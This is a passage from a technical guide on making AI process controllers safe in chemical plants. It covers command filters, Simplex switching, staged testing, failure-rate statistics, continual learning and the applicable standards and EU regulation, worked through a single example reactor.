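The trip protects the plant but stops production. A command filter can correct many bad commands before they cause a trip. Taukoor and colleagues mention a spray-coating machine on which a language model changes settings with no safety check, although the machine's developers noted that they could add one.

A simple filter for the example reactor begins with the distance to the AI's limit, **h = 170 − T**. At 160 °C, h is 10. The filter accepts a command only if, even in the worst disturbance,

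**h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now)**

where "next" means a minute later and γ (gamma) sets how fast the reactor may approach the limit. With γ = 0.2, the reactor may use up at most a fifth of the remaining distance each minute. Control theorists call a rule of this kind a discrete control barrier function. *CBF-RL* (2025), which applies barrier functions while a controller is still in training, cites earlier work that used the discrete form to guide a two-legged robot.

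In the worst disturbance, the reactor warms by 5 − 0.1u degrees in the next minute, so h(next) = h − 5 + 0.1u. Putting this into the condition gives the smallest opening that the filter allows:

**u ≥ 50 − 2h**

The valve must be at least 30% open at 160 °C and at least 48% open at 169 °C, where h is 1. If the AI sends a lower number, the filter replaces it with the minimum. The command "reduce cooling to 20%" from the previous section passes at 150 °C, where the minimum is 10%, but at 168 °C the filter raises it to 46%.

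Suppose that during the worst disturbance, with the temperature at 160 °C, the AI fails completely and commands the valve shut every minute. The filter instead sets the valve to 30%, 34% and then 37%, and the temperature rises to 162 °C, 163.6 °C and 164.9 °C. After ten minutes it is 168.9 °C. It approaches 170 °C but never reaches it, because each minute leaves at least four-fifths of the remaining distance. In normal operation the filter would hardly affect the AI's control, since the usual valve opening of 40% at 160 °C is well above the minimum.

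The guarantee depends on the reactor equation, though. If fouling halves the cooling, each percent removes only 0.05 degrees a minute. The filter still accepts 48% at 169 °C, but in the worst disturbance the temperature a minute later is

**169 + 5 − 0.05 × 48 = 171.6 °C.**

The filter then requires more cooling, but not enough. If the AI keeps requesting less than the minimum, the temperature passes 180 °C during the sixth minute. So the plant still needs the separate trip, which must not rely on the filter's thermometer or its assumption about the cooling.

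Engineers could design the filter for the fouled reactor instead. The minimum opening then becomes 100 − 4h, or 60% at 160 °C. On a clean reactor with no disturbance, that much coolant lowers the temperature until it settles at 155 °C, so the reactor can never run at its setpoint. It is better to measure the cooling regularly and recalculate the filter, with somebody checking each change.

A wrong temperature reading also defeats the filter. If the reactor is at 169 °C but the reading is 160 °C, the filter accepts 30%, and a minute later the reactor can be at 171 °C. Under IEC 61511, the analyst could not claim a filter like this as a safeguard against a sensor fault that also misled the AI. The analyst would have a stronger case for claiming a filter with its own sensor and processor as a safeguard against a bad command from the AI. But if the filter is part of the control system that caused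 the upset, the analyst can claim either the filter or the operator's response to the alarm, but not both.

More complicated plants need more complicated filters. Alhazmi's filter for his simulated chemical plant ran each proposed setpoint change or reconfiguration through a model of the next six hours and compared the result with doing nothing. It rejected an action if the model predicted that the action would trip the plant and doing nothing would not. The filter also limited how often the AI could change the same setpoint and how many actions it could take in total.

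The six-hour check never rejected anything in the main series of runs. This suggests the AI's proposals were good, but it leaves the filter almost untested. A plant that relies on a filter should send it deliberately dangerous commands and confirm that it blocks them.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex design switches control from the AI to a simple safe controller when a problem arises, instead of correcting the AI's commands one by one. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, the simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. Engineers first developed Simplex to test new controllers on dangerous equipment and to update controllers while they run. *GURU* credits the design to Sha (2001) and reports its use in flight control and spacecraft.

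The simple controller doesn't have to do everything the AI does. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this difference as fundamental to Simplex. On the example reactor, the AI might save coolant or increase the yield, while the proportional rule only has to keep the temperature below 170 °C. Engineers can check that rule by hand. At 170 °C it opens the valve to 90%, and even in the worst disturbance the reactor cools to 166 °C within a minute.

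The monitor has to switch to the simple proportional controller while that controller can still bring the temperature back down. If the monitor checks the temperature once a minute and has no access to the AI's next command, it must allow for a shut valve and the worst disturbance, which together can add 5 degrees before the next check. It should therefore switch at 165 °C. Suppose the reactor is at 164.9 °C when the AI shuts the valve. A minute later the temperature is 169.9 °C, the proportional controller takes over, and the reactor cools to about 166 °C in the following minute.

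If the handover took one minute longer, the reactor could gain another 5 degrees, so the monitor would have to switch at 160 °C. Because that is the setpoint, the monitor would constantly take control from the AI during normal operation. The simple controller therefore has to be running at all times, with up-to-date readings and a direct connection to the valve.

A more sophisticated monitor uses the AI's actual command to calculate every temperature the reactor could reach, and switches only if any of them is unsafe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* calls this real-time reachability. The calculation has to finish before the next decision is due, which is easy for one temperature and hard for a plant with hundreds of interacting readings.

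*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes drawbacks of both filters and Simplex. Filters that solve an optimisation problem while the system runs can make commands jump rapidly back and forth. Simplex can use the AI only where engineers can certify that the simple controller would recover, and a cautious calculation makes that region small. On the example reactor, the filter lets the AI operate at 168 °C, while the simple monitor takes control away at 165 °C.

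Their solution is to prepare several safe controllers and calculate, during operation, which states each one can recover from under current conditions. They tested it on a path-following robot, first in two kinds of simulation and then on physical hardware. The system stayed safe when the researchers injected faults, and it protected the robot from a controller that had learned by imitation. These tests are useful evidence that switching works outside a simulator, but they don't establish how reliably it would work over years in a plant, where the safe controller may have to manage a reaction that continues to produce heat.

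The closest evidence from running plants is the chiller trial by Luo and colleagues, in which control returned automatically to ordinary rules. In the example reactor, switching controllers would not solve the fouling problem. With half the cooling and the worst disturbance, even a fully open valve only holds the temperature steady, so no controller could cool the reactor back down.

A plant can combine the two designs. The filter corrects occasional bad commands, and the monitor hands over to the simple controller if the filter intervenes, say, five times in an hour. Without such a rule, a filter can hide that an AI is getting steadily worse. CISA likewise recommends setting thresholds at which the plant goes back to ordinary automation.

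*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* notes that engineers have to design the switching rule for each system. They also have to work out the filter's minimum openings for each system, because those in the example came from that reactor's own equation. Even if a general AI controller moves to a second plant unchanged, somebody has to build and check a new filter, monitor and simple controller there, and a seller's estimate of engineering hours should include that work.

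## Testing the controller before it runs and after it learns

The safeguards in the previous section limit what a bad command from the AI can do. Testing has to estimate how often the AI will give one, and the trip's required reliability depends on that rate. Engineers usually test in stages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a typical order: scenarios held back from training, stress tests in a simulator, replay on a digital twin, shadow mode, a small live run with safeguards, and full use only once monitoring and rollback (returning to the previous version) have passed their own tests. The team should write down the pass mark for each stage before it starts.

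### In the simulator

For the example reactor, the first stage might be several thousand simulated days in which the disturbance varies anywhere between −1 and +1. The AI passes if the temperature never exceeds 170 °C and settles within 3 °C of the setpoint.

Simulated tests can't reveal an error that the simulator and the controller share. If both assume a clean cooling system, the controller passes every simulated test but can still let the fouled reactor from the previous section exceed 170 °C, and simulating more days wouldn't help. It helps to test in a second simulator that other people built from other records, or to vary the cooling, the heat and the delays well beyond what anyone expects.

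In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026), researchers trained a controller for a fusion device on a reconstruction of one plasma discharge, then tested it unchanged on four reconstructions before using it on the device. It followed the target on all four, but the peak deviation was about 6 mm on one and 37 mm on another. A mistake in the reconstruction method could still have affected all four.

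*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator of a factory heating network whose electricity and gas totals came within 6% and 5% of the real ones over two days. The AI trained in it ran the real network stably but performed significantly worse than in simulation. Close totals can hide errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Several of the simulator's adjustable values had also ended up at the edge of their permitted range, a sign that something in the model or the measurements was still wrong. A buyer can ask a supplier whether that happened in its own simulator.

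*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) turns the pass mark into a formal rule. The plant specifies the noise, delays and drift that the controller must handle, and the largest share of such scenarios it may fail, 5% by default. Software searches a simulator for the conditions where the controller begins to fail. It then recommends deploying or rejecting the controller, or abstains, in which case the plant keeps its ordinary controller. The safety margin comes from about 500 other controllers whose failure shares in the simulator are known. In simulations of papermaking and the Tennessee Eastman process, 4.4% of the approved controllers were unsafe. That figure rose to 7.2% when conditions differed from the specification by 10%, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Regular recalibration reduced the last figure to 9.2%.

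Jang and colleagues state that their guarantees are relative to the simulator. The rule can also approve a controller that fails one stressed scenario in twenty. It is useful for rejecting controllers that aren't worth trying on a plant, but it provides little evidence about whether a controller fails once a year or once in ten years.

### Inducing faults on purpose

Next, engineers introduce faults deliberately. They freeze a sensor, delay a command, make a valve stick or cut the network, first in the simulator and then on the real equipment, perhaps with water in the vessel instead of reactants. For each fault, they write down which safeguard should act and how soon.

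If the AI's thermometer is frozen at 159 °C, as in the previous section, and there is no disturbance, the alarm at 165 °C should sound after ten minutes. If it doesn't, the alarm probably isn't independent of the frozen thermometer. The plant can pass this test even if the AI doesn't notice the fault.

This stage covers only the faults on the list. Twenty single faults make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and few plants will test them all. Harsher tests don't make up for the untested combinations. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, so passing a harsher test doesn't show that it will pass a milder one, whereas a beam that holds ten tonnes will hold five. A targeted search can find more with the same effort. The one in *DEPLOY-RL* needed 152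 simulator runs per controller, against 185 to 320 for the other search methods, though it handles only about five to ten kinds of stress at once.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the AI runs on live plant data, but its commands are only recorded, not carried out. This poses no risk to the plant and tests the AI on real noise, missing readings and late data, which simulators tend to leave out.

*BALLAST* (2026) proposes specific pass marks for a new site. It describes a defence system that keeps changing a plant's configuration to frustrate attackers, rather than an AI controller, but the procedure applies to both. The system observes the plant for 14 days and may proceed only if its digital twin's prediction error stays below 0.1 for seven days in a row.

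Shadow mode can't show what the AI's commands would have done. Suppose the existing controller holds the example reactor within 0.1 degrees of 160 °C, using a gain of 5, while the AI in shadow mode has learned a gain of 25, which would make the loop unstable. Because the temperature error is so small, the two controllers' commands never differ by more than 2 points of valve opening, and the log shows almost perfect agreement. If the AI then takes over when the reactor is 0.1 degrees too hot, each correction overshoots and leaves an error 1.5 times as large as the last. Within ten minutes the valve is swinging between shut and almost fully open. Feeding the same AI a temperature of 163 °C beforehand would have exposed the problem, because it would have commanded a valve opening of 100%.

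### Short supervised runs, then wider authority

In the first live runs, the AI controls only a small part of the plant while a person watches. *LC-Opt* (2025), a paper on data-centre cooling, starts with a non-critical part of the equipment. At the Fadhili gas plant, according to Engineer Live, Yokogawa moved the AI from a simulator to the real unit one subsection at a time and left the safety and interlock functions intact.

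On the example reactor, engineers could let the AI set the valve only between 35% and 50% during a four-hour day shift. With the valve at 35% in the worst disturbance, the reactor warms by 1.5 °C a minute, so it takes more than six minutes to go from 160 to 170 °C. With the valve shut, it would take two minutes. The AI passes if neither the operator nor the command filter nor the trip has to act.

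Runs like this leave out slow effects such as fouling, and operators pay unusual attention during them. In the heating network that Lademann and colleagues describe, the ordinary rules take over when a storage temperature leaves its permitted range, and the AI resumes automatically when the temperature returns. This is convenient, but each handover should count as a failed run until somebody has explained it.

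The controller's authority then widens one step at a time, for example from 50% to 60% or from day shifts to nights. Each step creates conditions that earlier runs didn't include. The second stage in *BALLAST* lasts another 14 days with a doubled safety margin, and any violation returns the system to a fixed configuration. Normal operation then halves that margin, so the system runs with a margin that neither stage tested.

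### What failure-free running proves

Suppose an AI controller fails dangerously at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which so quiet a run would happen only 5% of the time:

**e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/t ≈ 3/t**

A 35-day trial like Yokogawa's lasts 840 hours. If no dangerous failure occurs in that time, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/840 = 0.0036 an hour, or about 31 a year. A controller that averages ten dangerous failures a year would have a 38% chance of completing the trial without one.

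IEC 61511 lets an analyst assume that a basic control system has, at best, one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Supporting that figure takes 300,000 failure-free hours (3 divided by the failure rate), or about 34 plant-years. If one failure occurs, the 3 becomes 4.7 and the requirement grows to 54 plant-years.

The AI has failed if the filter corrects a dangerous command or an operator takes over just in time, even though the plant is unharmed. A trial that counts only accidents measures the AI and its safeguards together, so the analyst can't lower the measured accident rate again to account for the safeguards.

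Two papers from the early 1990s made this argument for aircraft and other critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000. A plant controller's target of one failure in 100,000 hours is much easier to test and falls within what they call moderate reliability, so 34 plant-years is a lot of testing but not an absurd amount.

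Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result for somebody with no prior knowledge of the software. After t hours without a failure, that person should put the chance of lasting a further s hours at t/(t + s), which is 50:50 for another t hours. After the 35-day trial, they should give the controller about a 9% chance of running for another year without a failure. Somebody with good reason to trust the design can expect more, but the extra confidence comes from that reason, not from the trial.

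The 3/t rule makes three assumptions:

- **The failure rate is constant.** Butler and Finelli note that a rate that varies needs even more testing, because the tester has to estimate it for each period. A trial in October says little about the coolant in August.
- **The controller doesn't change.** The hours belong to one version of the software with one set of learned values.
- **The conditions are representative.** If the coolant pump fails once a year on average, a 35-day trial has only a 9% chance of including such a failure.

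For rare events, the number of events matters more than the number of hours. After n events without a mistake, the upper bound on the chance of a mistake is about 3/n, so a controller must handle 30 coolant failures correctly to support a claim that it makes a mistake in at most one in ten. Rosenthal ran a language model above ordinary PID loops in 50 simulated runs, all under normal conditions, and had no failures, which is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 6%. The second stage in *BALLAST* requires 5,000 configuration changes without a violation. Meeting that requirement would still be consistent with more than 30 violations a year, because the system makes at least 50,000 changes a year in normal use.

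### Three ways around the 34 years

A simulator that runs a thousand times faster than the plant gets through 300,000 hours of operation in under two weeks, but running it longer does not remove the errors that all its runs share. Looking back at their paper twenty years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that cheap computing shifts the doubt to whether the test equipment and the program that checks the answers can be trusted.

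**Pooled sites** supply real operating hours. Fifty identical reactors running the same version collect 34 plant-years in about eight months, but the resulting bound applies to the average reactor. If one of the 50 has unusually dirty coolant, its own eight months exclude only rates above 4.4 failures a year, and the other 49 add little evidence because they don't share its problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) describe this as uncertainty about whether the new case belongs to the population at all, and add that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. The supplier should therefore break the pooled hours down by site, version and operating conditions.

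**Formal proof** does not require counting operating hours, but it suits some parts of the system better than others. The command filter for the example reactor takes a temperature and a valve command and returns a valve opening. Readings from 0 to 200 °C in steps of 0.1 °C and commands in whole percents give about 200,000 possible inputs, and a computer can check them all in seconds. Nobody can do this for a neural network that reads 50 sensors. A proof also applies to a description of the plant, not the plant itself, so checking all 200,000 inputs would not reveal that the cooling had halved. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argue that proofs and good practice mainly support a probability that the software has no faults at all, rather than an upper limit on its failure rate. They also complain that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

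The remaining option is to **rest the safety claim on the simpler protection**. An unproven AI is tolerable if the trip is good enough. Take the previous section's reactor with an operator who misses one alarm in ten and a relief valve that fails one time in a hundred. If the plant has only a clean 35-day trial to go on, it has to allow for 31 upsets a year:

**31 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 0.031 runaways a year without the trip.**

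The tolerable frequency was once in 100,000 years, so the trip would have to cut the risk about 3,100-fold. After three plant-years without a failure, the upper bound on the AI's upset rate is one a year, and the trip has to cut the risk only 100-fold. Each tenfold increase in the trip's risk reduction makes the required trial ten times shorter.

In most plants this is the best of the three, because engineers can test a trip directly by feeding it a high temperature signal. But the calculation used to justify the trip is also a claim that could be wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, remarks that the expensive analyses used to justify dangerous systems "are so often wrong". Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, defends calculating reliability figures, arguing that they can be obtained in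 some cases and that a company that only follows a standard in those cases may miss chances to reduce the risk.

### What changes when the controller learns in service

Everything above assumes a fixed controller, but Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that a controller should keep learning. They give four reasons why a fixed controller goes out of date: its own actions alter what it controls, the equipment changes, the goals change, and situations arise that training never included. In their simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a fixed controller eventually failed while one that kept learning coped. They say that a fixed controller either degrades unsafely or needs people to step in, and that both carry risks.

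They are right that a plant keeps changing after its software is frozen. But their successful commercial examples are a code-completion tool and Lyft's matching of drivers to passengers, where a mistake means a rejected suggestion or a longer wait. They also limit the argument to systems with a trustworthy reward signal, and acknowledge that a failing sensor, which is routine on a plant, can corrupt the learning.

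ARC's makers promised adaptation without downtime for retraining. TNO's *AutoAdapt*, a Dutch research programme on vehicles and satellite links, claims that monitoring adaptations in use removes the need for much of the laboratory testing beforehand. But monitoring finds a bad adaptation only after the controller has used it, and the example reactor can warm by 5 degrees in the first minute.

A controller that learns can also lose old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose the reactor's AI uses the proportional rule but learns the valve's resting position from recent weeks. In winter the coolant is cold, the disturbance stays near −1 and the resting position drifts from 40% to 30%. In the first hot week the disturbance rises to +1, the reactor needs 50%, and the AI doesn't supply that until the temperature reaches 164 °C. With the original 40% it would have settled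 at 162 °C. (An ordinary integral term would correct either error in minutes, so this particular job may not need machine learning at all.)

The AI's own actions make forgetting worse. A good controller keeps the reactor between 159 and 161 °C, so its newest data contain almost nothing about 168 °C. If it retrains only on recent data, it gradually becomes less accurate at the temperatures where mistakes matter most. Its actions can also change the plant. If it saves coolant by keeping the flow low, deposits may build up faster, and its new training data then come from a more heavily fouled reactor.

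Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, measured both forgetting and safety on simulated robots. One robot had to stay below a speed limit while the researchers removed and restored its legs. A method designed to respect the limit lost about 59% of what it had gained on a task by the time that task came round again. A method designed to prevent forgetting lost 24%, but broke the limit about 13 times as much. The researchers see a fundamental tension between staying safe and preventing forgetting. Their table is less conclusive, because another method designed to respect the limit also lost only 24%. Mixing old data into the training, the usual remedy for forgetting, gave the lowest final score on this robot and ran out of memory on the larger tasks.

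More worrying for a plant, violations rose whenever the robot's body changed, even though the speed limit stayed the same. The algorithms were also told when each change happened and had to respect the limit only on average. A plant's controller would have neither advantage, although plants often change more gradually than a robot that loses a leg.

### Frozen, updated or always learning

Each update also weakens the evidence from earlier running. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make software, and that only a long run without trouble can show that it hasn't. Strictly, the count of failure-free hours therefore returns to zero with each new version. At a single site, a controller that runs unchanged for five years without failing can reach a bound of 0.6 failures a year. The bound never falls below 3 with yearly updates, 36 with monthly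 updates, or about 1,100 with daily retraining, as in the chiller trial by Luo and colleagues.

The five-year figure is valid only if the plant has stayed the same as well, so engineers need to check the plant regularly when the controller is frozen. Scheduled updates suit plants that change slowly, because engineers can repeat the tests before each version takes over. The next section covers whether the law also requires a new approval.

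Continuous learning is defensible when the tests cover every form the controller could take. Suppose the controller sets the valve opening to u = c + K·e, where e is the number of degrees above 160 °C, and learning may change only c (between 40 and 60) and K (between 5 and 8). Suppose also that each percent of opening always removes between 0.06 and 0.1 degrees a minute. With any permitted c and K, each correction moves the temperature part of the way toward the point where it would settle. The highest such point, in the worst disturbance, is 168.7 °C. A temperature that starts below 168.7 °C therefore stays below it, even if the controller changes both c and K every minute.

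This is close to adaptive control, an older discipline that adjusts a controller's values while it runs. Coursey and colleagues note that the traditional methods need a known model structure. A neural network's thousands of weights have no simple ranges to enforce, so engineers have to limit its commands with a filter instead. In both cases, learning must not change the limits.

### One update of the example reactor's controller

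Suppose version 6 of the AI follows the proportional rule, u = 40 + 5e, and each percent of valve opening initially removes 0.1 degrees a minute. Deposits reduce that rate by 0.005 degrees a minute each month, so after four months it is 0.08. The reactor then settles at 162 °C, or 164.5 °C in the worst disturbance. If nobody acts, the worst-case temperature passes 170 °C after nearly nine months.

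Engineers first confirm the cause by holding the valve at 45% and then at 55%, and comparing how fast the temperature changes. The two rates differ by 0.8 degrees a minute, compared with 1.0 in a clean reactor. A steady disturbance affects both rates equally, so it cancels out. Engineers repeat the measurement several times because the disturbance may not be steady.

Next they correct the filter, before changing the AI. At 169 °C the old filter allows an opening of 48%, which could now let the reactor reach 170.2 °C within a minute. The new minimum opening, in percent, is 62.5 − 2.5h, where h is still the number of degrees below 170 °C.

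The learning program then proposes u = 50 + 12.5e. In the simulator, this controller removes any error in one minute, so it gets an excellent score. The engineers also test a gentler controller with a gain of 6.25.

| Test | u = 50 + 12.5e | u = 50 + 6.25e |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Today's reactor, worst disturbance | Settles at 161 °C | Settles at 162 °C |
| Heavier fouling (0.06), worst disturbance | Settles at 162.7 °C | Settles at 165.3 °C |
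| Clean reactor, no disturbance | Settles at 159.2 °C | Settles at 158.4 °C |
| Today's reactor, commands a minute late, 2 degrees too hot | Swings between 158 and 162 °C without end | Within half a degree after three minutes |
| Clean reactor, commands a minute late | Swings grow | Settles |

The first candidate does best in every test except those with a delay, but the engineers reject it because a one-minute delay is quite likely on a busy network. They also test on a clean reactor to check whether a candidate has forgotten how to control one, since a maintenance crew will eventually remove the deposits and the cooling will return to 0.1 overnight.

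The gentler candidate becomes version 7 and spends a week in shadow mode. Its commands should exceed those of version 6 by exactly 10 + 1.25e points, so any other difference points to an installation mistake, such as a stale reading. It then runs for three supervised day shifts before entering normal operation.

The record of the update has to let somebody reconstruct it years later:

| Entry | For version 7 |
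| --- | --- |
| Reason | Cooling down from 0.1 to 0.08, with the valve measurements |
| Data used | Four months, minus 40 minutes when the thermometer was stuck |
| Other software | Versions of the simulator and the filter |
| Tests | All results, including those of the rejected candidate |
| Evidence so far | Version 6: about 2,900 hours without a dangerous failure; version 7: none |
| Approval | Who signed, and when the version took over |
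| Rollback | To version 6, while the cooling is above 0.056 |

Before version 7 takes over, the engineers also set the conditions for rolling it back. Version 7 should never let the temperature exceed 162 °C by more than the thermometer's noise, and in normal running its commands stay above the filter's minimum. A reading of 164 °C or a single correction by the filter therefore means that some assumption is wrong. Either one automatically returns the plant to version 6, and version 7 stays off until somebody has found the cause and signed off on its return.

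Rolling back the software doesn't reverse changes in the plant. Version 6 keeps the reactor below 170 °C only while each percent of opening removes at least 0.056 degrees a minute, so the record includes that limit. If the cooling is weaker than that, the operators need a different fallback or have to stop the reaction. The filter must stay at its new version when the AI is rolled back, because the old filter is based on a clean reactor.

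## Getting the controller approved

Before an AI system controls anything, the plant's management has to approve the change, as it did for version 7 in the previous section. If the AI is part of the safety system, an independent assessor has to agree as well. In the EU, a notified body (a government-authorised testing organisation) may have to examine the product before anyone can sell it. Inspectors can ask for the evidence later.

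How much evidence they need depends mostly on whether the AI runs the plant or protects it. In one version of the example reactor, the AI only chooses the temperature setpoint, within the limits set earlier, while a PID loop moves the valve and a conventional trip acts at 180 °C. In a second version, the AI itself is the trip. It reads several temperatures and pressures and decides when to stop the reaction. A plant might want this because a learned trip could recognise a runaway before the temperature reaches 180 °C.

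### What the standards ask of safety software

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety systems that contain electronics or software, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. Software doesn't wear out, so its faults are design mistakes, and IEC 61508 prescribes how engineers work in order to prevent them. They write down what the function must do, trace each part of the program to a requirement, test the parts, and analyse the effect of any later change before making it. The recommended techniques become stricter as the SIL rises. IEC 61511 has simpler rules for programs written in the restricted languages of plant controllers, but it refers engineers to IEC 61508 for programs in general programming languages, which would normally include a neural network.

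This method works well for a conventional trip. "At 180 °C or above, stop the reaction" is a single comparison, and anyone can see which requirement it meets. A learned trip may have thousands of weights, none of which corresponds to a requirement.

Some common test measures are also less useful for neural networks. One is the share of program statements that the tests have executed. A simple neural network does the same multiplications for every input, so engineers can score 100% by testing a single temperature reading and learn almost nothing. Retraining complicates approval too, because it can change every weight at once, leaving no part that engineers can treat as unaffected.

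At SIL 2 and above, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults. This advice does not ban learned software, but the edition gives engineers little help in justifying any other use of AI.

### TR 5469 and its successor

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469, tries to fill that gap. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

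- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review it under the existing safety standards.
- **Class II:** the existing standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify the properties it needs and methods to achieve them.
- **Class III:** nobody yet knows a suitable set of properties and methods.

A second scale, of usage levels, describes what the AI does. At level A the AI is part of the safety function, and at level B engineers use it only to develop a safety function. Both levels have subdivisions, and at A1 the AI can make the decision automatically. At level C the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D, separation and limits on the AI's behaviour prevent it from affecting the safety function.

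The AI trip is therefore at level A1. The setpoint AI is at level C if its mistakes make the conventional trip act more often, but arguably at level D if the setpoint limits prevent this.

For class II, engineers choose properties such as robustness and verifiability, then set methods and pass marks for each. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) presents a late draft of the report. Under verifiability, it lists how to determine when verification is complete, the question an assessor most needs answered.

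They also describe three designs. A non-AI backup can take over, as in Simplex, or a supervisor can restrict the AI to safe actions, as a command filter does. If neither is possible, several AI systems can vote. Egawa and Mariani suggest using different teams, training data and sensors for each.

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains guidance but no requirements to certify against. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024, and the examples part was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. A supplier who claims to meet TS 22440 should be able to say which part and which draft they mean.

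### The EU's machinery law

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It lets most manufacturers assess their own machines. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Regulation on machinery products*, six categories must be assessed by a third party. Two of them concern machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. The manufacturer can have the third party, called a notified body, examine the design, assess the manufacturer's quality system, or verify each unit.

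It isn't settled whether "self-evolving" includes an AI that stopped learning before sale. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, argues that it does, because the unpredictability comes from training and remains afterwards. But the Regulation's rules on risk assessment refer to hazards that arise later from the machine's "intended evolution", which suggests the term means AI that keeps learning in service. Before paying for a safety component whose AI no longer learns, buyers should get a notified body's view in writing.

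Some of the rules also cover AI that only controls a machine. The machine may not change its own settings, even while learning, if the change could create a hazard. A self-evolving control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must always be possible to correct the machine. Manufacturers must make it possible to keep logs of safety-software versions for five years after each upload, and of a self-evolving safety system's decisions for one year.

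### The AI Act after the Omnibus

Most duties in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, apply only to "high-risk" systems. An industrial AI can fall into this group if it is a safety component of a product that needs third-party assessment, or a safety component in the running of critical infrastructure, which includes the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Chemical plants and refineries are not listed as critical infrastructure in their own right.

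In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties and moved machinery to a separate regulatory track.

| High-risk AI in | Original date | Date now | Law that sets the duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | AI Act |
| Products such as pressure equipment | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | AI Act |
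| Machinery | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Machinery Regulation |

The European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that match the AI Act's. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, EUROGIP expects manufacturers to need one assessment instead of two, but cautions that this depends on what the Commission writes. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains.

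A chemical plant may gain little from the move, because pressure equipment remains directly under the AI Act. EU law on pressure equipment generally requires third-party assessment of devices that keep a vessel within its limits. The AI trip on the example reactor would probably be one of these devices, so its supplier would have to meet the AI Act's own requirements from August 2028.

The Omnibus also clarified that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or automation is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A system on the market before the high-risk duties start to apply to it is exempt from them until its design changes significantly, so a supplier who keeps redesigning the controller could lose that exemption.

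### The United States, Britain and China

OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, issued its process safety rule in 1992, and the rule does not mention AI. It covers plants that hold more than specified amounts of hazardous chemicals. Before changing the technology, equipment or procedures of a process at such a plant, the employer must record the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last and who authorises it. The employer must also train affected workers before the changed process starts up.

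The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which is one that satisfies the design specification. If the AI's specification is only "holds the reactor at 160 °C", a plant could argue that every new version is a replacement in kind and needs no review. The specification should therefore include the software version. For a controller that learns in service, it should also include the allowed range for each learned value, like the ranges for c and K in the previous section. A change outside those ranges would then clearly need a new review.

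Britain also relies on general safety law. HSE expects employers to assess the risks of AI that affects health and safety, and to reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable. Its older guidance called direct control by a learning system "novel", so a plant should expect questions about it. Northern Ireland differs because EU machinery law applies there under the Windsor Framework, its post-Brexit trade arrangement, according to a paper at the Northern Ireland Assembly. China has adopted both IEC standards as national standards, so learned safety software faces the same difficulties there.

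### The two reactors compared

| | AI chooses setpoints | AI is the trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IEC 61511 | Part of basic control; the analyst may assume 0.1 dangerous failures a year at best | Must meet the full requirements for its SIL |
| TR 5469 | Level C, or D if well limited | Level A1 |
| EU law | Usually not a safety component | High-risk, normally with a notified body |
| OSHA rule | Review of the change | The same review, plus proof that the trip follows good engineering practice |

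The two uses differ most in the evidence they need. If the trip may fail at most once in 100 emergencies, then by the earlier 3/n rule an AI acting as the trip would have to handle about 300 representative emergencies without a mistake. At one emergency a year, that would take 300 years. Engineers can test a conventional trip with a false temperature signal, but a learned trip responds to patterns across several instruments. To test it, they would need 300 realistic runaways, nearly all of them simulated. The setpoint AI doesn't need this proof, because the conventional trip still works when the AI is wrong.

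A good objection to treating the first reactor so lightly is that an AI that only changes setpoints can still create hazards. It can run the reactor closer to its limit, or cause more upsets and so require a better trip, as in the earlier hazard analysis. Reviewers who considered only the AI's label would miss these hazards.

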